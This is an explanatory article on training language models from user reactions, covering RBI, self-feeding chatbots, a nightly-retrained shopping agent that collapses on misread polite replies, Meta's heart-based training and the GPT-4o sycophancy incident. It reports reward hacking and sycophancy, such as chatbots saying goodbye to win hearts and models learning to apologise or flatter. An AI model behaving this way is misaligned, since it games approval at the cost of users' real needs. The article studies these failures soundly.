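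The error shared by the frozen model's scores cancels because GRPO compares the attempts only with one another. Tan and colleagues left the delivered attempt out of the group because its score came from the user, who tended to score less generously than the frozen model, so it would have looked worse than it was. In 54 of the 100 tasks, the delivered attempt was clearly better than average, and mixing the two kinds of scores would have discouraged it in 29 of those 54.

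The method also tolerated bad comments. After a short training run in which 80 percent of the comments were deliberately misleading, the assistant scored 29.0, compared with 28.2 when it trained without feedback and 21.3 before training. However, the numerical scores stayed accurate in this test, and real users can get those wrong too. Training took 24 hours on eight graphics processors, about a third longer than the 18 hours for learning from delivered attempts alone.

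Private attempts have two limits for a dialogue model. The assistant samples them from its own probabilities, so if it has settled on one way of doing a task, all seven will probably be alike and earn similar scores, leaving few differences to use in the update. They also require a task that the system can restart from saved files. A model can retry its answer to a single question, but to replay a longer conversation it would have to guess what the user would have written next.

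## What real users' reactions add and what exploration cannot repair

The scripted teacher of 2016 sometimes withheld a reward, but it never praised a wrong answer. People do praise wrong answers, either out of politeness or because they can't tell that the answer is wrong. Exploration gives a model reactions to more of its possible answers, which helps only if those reactions are right often enough.

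### The trial with human teachers

Li and colleagues also tested their methods with people. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote questions about films in their own words. The memory network first trained on 1,000 of these questions with the right answers and reached 33.3 percent accuracy. It then answered 10,000 more, and workers wrote a short reply to each answer. These replies varied far more than the scripted ones. When asked about films on the subject of supermarkets, the model answered "supermarket," and a worker replied, "There were many options and this one was not among them."

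The workers wrote text but didn't assign rewards. Li and colleagues knew the right answers, so they could add the rewards themselves and vary how many of the new examples had one. The table shows accuracy on about 8,000 other questions written by workers.

| Method | No rewards | Rewards on 10% | Rewards on 50% | Rewards on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBI | 33.3% | 34.0% | 36.5% | 37.5% |
| FP | 35.8% | 35.8% | 35.8% | 35.8% |
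| RBI and FP together | 43.1% | 43.8% | 44.3% | 44.1% |

The combined method gained mostly from the workers' words. It reached 43.1 percent without any new rewards, and a full set of rewards added only one point.

RBI alone gained little even with all the rewards. The model was right about a third of the time, so it received roughly 3,300 rewards. Together with the first 1,000 questions, that makes about 4,300 correct examples. Supervised training on 5,000 questions with correct answers reached 42.9 percent accuracy, well above RBI's 37.5. The rewarded examples probably taught the model less because they all came from questions it could already answer.

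Li and colleagues also replaced the workers' replies with scripted ones. With all the rewards, the combined method scored 40.8 percent when the script only said yes or no, 47.8 percent when it gave the right answer after about half of the mistakes, and 49.4 percent when it did so after all of them. With the workers' replies, the method scored 44.1 percent, so they were more useful than a plain yes or no but less useful than the scripted corrections.

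This trial could not show whether a model collapses when it learns from people. A single fixed version of the model gave all 10,000 answers, and the workers never responded to a model trained on their earlier replies. Li and colleagues did run a second round, but with scripted reactions. The workers were also unusually good teachers. They had the right answers in front of them, replied to every answer, and risked losing their pay if they pasted the same reply repeatedly.

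### A chatbot that asks what it should have said

Ordinary conversation has no list of right answers, so the system has to infer from the user's next message whether its answer was good. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built a "self-feeding" chatbot for small talk that did this. A classifier read each user's message and estimated whether the user was satisfied. If the user seemed satisfied, the chatbot stored the message as an example of a good reply to what came before it. If not, the chatbot asked what it should have said and later trained on predicting the user's answer, as in forward prediction.

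Both kinds of example helped. A chatbot trained on 20,000 replies from conversations between people picked the right reply out of 20 candidates 30.3 percent of the time. Adding 60,000 examples of each new kind raised its accuracy to 39.7 percent.

Hancock and colleagues also tried something close to RBI, training the chatbot on its own replies when users seemed satisfied. Adding 32,000 such replies lowered accuracy from 30.3 to 22.7 percent. Adding about as many of its replies without any selection lowered it to 19.3 percent, so selecting by satisfaction prevented only a small part of the loss in accuracy. They then trained a classifier to find very good replies. Even when it had to find only a tenth of the very good replies, at most 70 percent of those it picked were very good. They explain that good replies are harder to detect than bad ones because complaints resemble one another, while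 after a good reply the conversation simply continues.

RBI worked in 2016 because the teacher's rewards were never wrong. These results suggest that RBI can make a model worse when the system has to guess which answers deserved a reward.

### A shopping assistant that learns every night

Hancock and colleagues retrained their chatbot once, between two rounds of collecting feedback. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, collected feedback and retrained a model every day, for periods ranging from two weeks to a year. The model was a Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone. Its task was to search WebShop, a simulated shop with 1,000 products in this version, and buy something that suited a given request.

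Each day went as follows:

1. The model attempted 30 shopping tasks, sampling its actions at a temperature of 0.7.
2. A simulated user reacted to each attempt.
3. A judge decided which attempts were good enough to learn from.
4. At night, the model trained on the accepted attempts, along with recent ones from earlier days.
5. The next morning, it took an exam on 50 other tasks, this time always choosing its top-rated action.

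This is essentially RBI with sampled answers, but with the judge in place of the teacher's reward. Most judges also allowed the model one retry after a bad attempt, and the model trained to prefer a successful retry to the original. Kongsilp calls each run a life and ran 127 of them, most with the same setup but different judges. The untrained model scored 13 on the exam, where 100 means every purchase matched its request perfectly.

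| Judge | Simulated user | Average score on day 14 | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | Plain | 63.2 | 61 after a year (one life) |
| The model itself | Plain | 27.0 | – |
| The model itself, given the user's words | Plain | 23.1 | 5 after a year (other lives) |
| A rule that never misreads the user | Plain | 41.6 | – |
| Separate reader, version 1 | Plain | 39.7 | – |
| Separate reader, version 2 | Realistic | 22.5 | – |
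| Separate reader, version 3 | Realistic | 45.1 | 14.7 after 60 days |
| No training | Plain | 14.2 | – |

When the model was judged by the true outcome, its score reached about 62 within a week and stayed there. The models that judged themselves learned almost as fast at first, averaging 55 after a week, or 45 if they also saw the user's words. All of them then declined, and three of the five year-long runs ended at zero. None of the four designs for the trained part of the network prevented the decline, including those meant to protect earlier learning.

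The judge may not explain the whole difference, because the runs with true outcomes had no retries. But the model explored the same way in all of these runs, so its sampling was not enough to prevent the decline.

### How politeness stopped the model from buying

The separate readers were small frozen models that saw the user's request and reaction but not what the shopping model had done. In the first version, the user either said nothing or gave one fixed kind of comment for each outcome. For the second version, Kongsilp made the user more realistic. This user might thank the assistant, complain, give up politely, or move on without a word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the messages.

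With this user, two of the five lives reached scores of 55 and 57. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. In each of those three, the reader had mistaken one to three polite give-ups for success. In one case, a shopper wanted loafers and the model bought nothing. The shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the reader gave the attempt its highest rating.

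"Collapse" here means that the model stopped completing purchases. The twelve collapsed models in the WebShop experiments made a purchase in only 4 percent of the tasks. Before training, the model bought something in 19 percent of the exam tasks, with an average score of 67 per purchase, which gives the overall score of 13. After two weeks of training on true outcomes, it bought something in 99 percent of them, with an average score of 63 per purchase. So the model had learned to complete purchases but had not learned to choose better products.

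The shopping model trained on wrong examples, whereas label collapse can happen even when every training example is correct. In both failures, though, the model's behavior affects what it trains on next. A shopping model that rarely buys produces mostly failed attempts, and some of those become training examples. Kongsilp counted purchases but didn't measure how varied the searches or products were, so we can't tell from these runs whether the model's choices also narrowed.

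A rough calculation shows why the first night was dangerous. If the untrained model buys as rarely in practice as in the exam, about 24 of its 30 attempts end without a purchase, and the simulated user gives up after about half of these. In a test on recorded reactions, the second reader mistook 15.8 percent of give-ups and polite complaints for success. At that rate, about two failures would be treated as successes on the first day. The model would have few correct examples to outweigh them, because it makes only about six purchases and the user clearly approves of at most 60 percent of those.

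Kongsilp's third reader rates a reaction only after checking that it is a clear verdict on the result. It mistook 1.0 percent of give-ups and polite complaints for success, or about one every eight days by the same calculation. Four of five lives scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single give-up on the first night. This reader's training instructions included an example almost identical to the loafers case, so its success with this simulated user is weak evidence of how it would do with other people.

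A larger reader might not solve the problem. Kongsilp used a 32-billion-parameter model to write and label training examples for the small readers. That model misread as approval about half of the sarcastic and politely unhappy reactions it had written.

### Failed attempts among the lessons

Kongsilp compared 97 two-week lives and found that those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons usually ended with lower scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. Excluding the lives that learned from true outcomes weakened the correlation to −0.61.

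Part of this correlation is circular, as Kongsilp points out, because a collapsed model can only produce failures. The first night gives better evidence, since all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 lives with a separate reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, twelve ended at 28 or above, and one never learned anything.

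In longer runs, keeping failures out of the lessons did not prevent decline. The four surviving lives with the third reader fell to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and between 9 and 22 by day 60, although at most 10 percent of their lessons were failures. They received about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the models that learned from true outcomes. The shortage of lessons may not fully explain the decline, because some models with the first reader had even fewer and kept their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp suggests limiting a model that learns from true outcomes to two lessons a day to test whether the shortage is the cause.

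### When exploration helps with wrong reactions

If mistaken approvals are rare and equally likely for every wrong answer, exploration can still help. Suppose users approve half of the right answers and 5 percent of the wrong ones. When "bathroom" is the right answer, it is ten times as likely to be approved as any wrong place. With enough attempts, a model that compares these approval rates will find the right answer.

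RBI doesn't compare rates. It trains on every approved answer, so the number of wrong ones matters. If a share p of the model's answers are right, and users approve of a share t of the right answers and f of the wrong ones, the share of wrong answers among the approved ones is

f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + tp)

With t at 50 percent and f at 5 percent, if a model is right 90 percent of the time, 1 percent of its training examples are wrong. If it then answers at random half the time, the share of wrong examples rises to 8 percent with six labels and 11 percent with a very long list of labels. With a reliable teacher, random answers reduce the accuracy users see but never add a wrong example to the training set.

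The shopping model had the same difficulty. By the figures above, an attempt without a purchase earned a mistaken approval about 8 percent of the time, while a perfect purchase was much more likely to earn a real one. But unsuccessful attempts were so common at first that they could make up most of what the model learned from. A method that compared success rates might have taught the model to buy, though Kongsilp did not test one.

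Exploration does harm when users reward a wrong answer more often than the right one. Suppose they reward "kitchen" half the time when it is right, but reward a friendly apology for not finding Mary 60 percent of the time. A greedy model that has never apologized may continue to answer "kitchen". A model that explores will discover the apology, and if it maximizes reward, it will eventually apologize to everyone. Cursor's programming model similarly learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Fixing this kind of failure requires changing the reward, since more random answers would only help the model find the apology sooner.

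Accurate numerical scores may protect a model from misleading comments. Tan and colleagues' file assistant reached 29.0 after training with scores and mostly misleading comments, and 29.1 after training with scores alone. Most of what it learned may therefore have come from the scores.

### Customers who cannot see the result

Kongsilp's last experiment used τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service test in which customers can't check the assistant's work because it changes bookings and orders in a database they never see. Gemini 3 Flash played the customers, so all the users in the study were simulated, although the readers had trained partly on reactions from real conversations.

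The third reader was generally right about these customers, who sincerely thanked the assistant, often without knowing that it had used the wrong payment method or broken a rule. Before any training, the reader detected approval after 50 percent of completed retail tasks and 6 percent of failed ones, so retail customers' thanks were informative. For airline tasks, the figures were 6 percent of completed tasks and 30 percent of failed ones. This may be partly because the right response to some airline requests is to refuse them.

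Of the approved conversations the assistant trained on, 80 percent were failures. A model with 1.7 billion parameters completed 23 percent of the exam tasks before this training and 4 percent after 30 days. On airline tasks, it fell from 25 to 2 percent. Neither reading the customers' reactions more accurately nor exploring more could have fixed the airline training data, because customers approved of failure more often than success.

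The models that learned from true outcomes had a different problem, closer to label collapse. All their lessons were correct, but about three quarters came from airline tasks, where the small models succeeded most often. The larger model's score rose from 28 to 35 percent on airline tasks, but fell from 11 to 6 percent on retail tasks and from 32 to 10 percent on telephone-service tasks, which it never practised. Learning from successes may have narrowed the model toward what it already did well. But there were only three lives of each kind, and the airline and retail changes are within the noise of the exam. Drawing lessons equally from each kind of task, as data balancing did for user reactions, might help, but Kongsilp did not try it.

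### Hearts, thumbs and goodbyes

Companies have also trained chatbots on real users' reactions at a much larger scale. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart symbols that people can attach to messages from Meta AI, Meta's chatbot. About one message in a thousand gets a heart. One model learned from a million examples to predict which messages would get one. A language model with 70 billion parameters then wrote four answers to each prompt, and the training favoured those that the first model rated likely to get a heart. On other prompts, the training rewarded helpfulness and safety.

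Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with how often users actually gave hearts. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the version trained most strongly for hearts received 28 percent more hearts than one trained without them. A version with a third of that weight on hearts received 9.7 percent more. Because hearts are rare, the 28 percent increase is only about 28 additional hearts per 100,000 messages.

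The side effects grew with the weight given to hearts. The helpfulness score fell by 4 percent in the milder version and 16 percent in the stronger one. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7 percent to 2.0 and 2.8 percent, respectively, and the stronger version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had not finished. Both versions ended answers with a follow-up question about half as often as before. The model that predicted hearts was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so Han and colleagues considered it useful mainly for tone.

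Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, but people often give a heart at the end of a conversation. The records don't show whether users liked the goodbye or were leaving anyway. Exploration might help here. If the chatbot said goodbye at random moments and users reacted coldly, the predictions of which messages receive hearts could be corrected. Exploration can correct a wrong estimate of what users reward, but it cannot help when they really do reward a false but cheerful answer.

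OpenAI had a more serious problem in April 2025, when an update to its model GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users, confirm their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the users in a small live test liked it, and the company released the update, then began withdrawing it three days later. A live test that measures success by users' approval can miss the same problems as a reward based on that approval.

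### Learning from what people write next

Many more people comment on a chatbot's answers than rate them. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), another group that included Weston, sorted the messages in a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5 percent of the messages, the user tried again with some feedback, such as a request for more detail. Only 1.3 percent expressed praise. A method that needs praise, such as RBI, would therefore have far fewer examples here than one that can use complaints. In forward prediction, a nearly perfect model received only praise, but these users might mostly send it new requests.

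They tested two ways of using the conversations to train an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model. In one, the model rewrote an unsatisfactory answer using the user's comment and was then trained to prefer the new version. In the other, it wrote 64 answers to each request, and a scoring model picked the best and worst according to a summary of that user's preferences. A language model judge preferred the original model's answers to ChatGPT's 32.5 percent of the time. That rate rose to 52.0 percent after training on rewrites and 51.3 percent after training on the scored answers.

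In a separate comparison on real users' requests, training on rewrites gained 23.4 points with a quality filter but only 2.5 without one. The filter discarded rewrites that the scoring model rated below the original answer, along with other low-quality examples. Users suggested the improvements, but selecting among them depended on another model's ratings. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports mixed results from training on users' comments, and describes a user who praised a model for an answer obtained by bypassing its safety rules.

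The experiments differ in how much of the loop they cover:

| Study | Who reacted | Updates | Exploration | Measure of how varied the answers were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hancock and colleagues | Paid workers | Retrained once between two collections | None; always the top-rated reply | None |
| Kongsilp | Simulated users | Every night | Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 | None; counted purchases |
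| Han and colleagues | Meta AI users | One round of training, then a live test | Four sampled answers per prompt, scored by models | None in general; tracked tone, length, goodbyes and follow-up questions |
| Jin and colleagues | ChatGPT users, in old conversations | None based on new reactions | In one method, 64 sampled answers per request, scored by a model | None; measured only the variety of requests |

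Both studies of real chatbot users sampled several answers without showing them to the users, and relied on another model to score them. Neither study deliberately gave people unusual answers to see how they would react. Jin and colleagues also replaced ChatGPT's original answers with ones written by their own model, so the users had never seen the answers that their comments helped to correct. Jin and colleagues expect major gains from a model that keeps learning from its own conversations, but leave that for future work.

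### When users finish the work themselves

Some products can learn from what users do instead of what they say. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that suggests code to programmers at Tencent Cloud. When the model makes a suggestion, the system records the code before and after the cursor. Once the programmer has moved on, it treats whatever code is now between those two parts as the right answer. Another language model shortens this to the part the programmer needed at the time. After the model was trained on these examples, programmers accepted 35.7 percent of its suggestions, up from 25.7 percent.

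This method doesn't need random suggestions or a way to interpret polite replies. If the model suggests "kitchen" and the programmer types "bathroom", the system gets the missing answer even if the model would never have suggested it. The programmer also has more reason to get the code right than a shopper who is about to leave has to be frank. But programmers can overlook mistakes, and a faulty suggestion that stays in the code becomes a training example. Also, most people who ask a chatbot a question never write out the right answer, because they asked in order to learn it.
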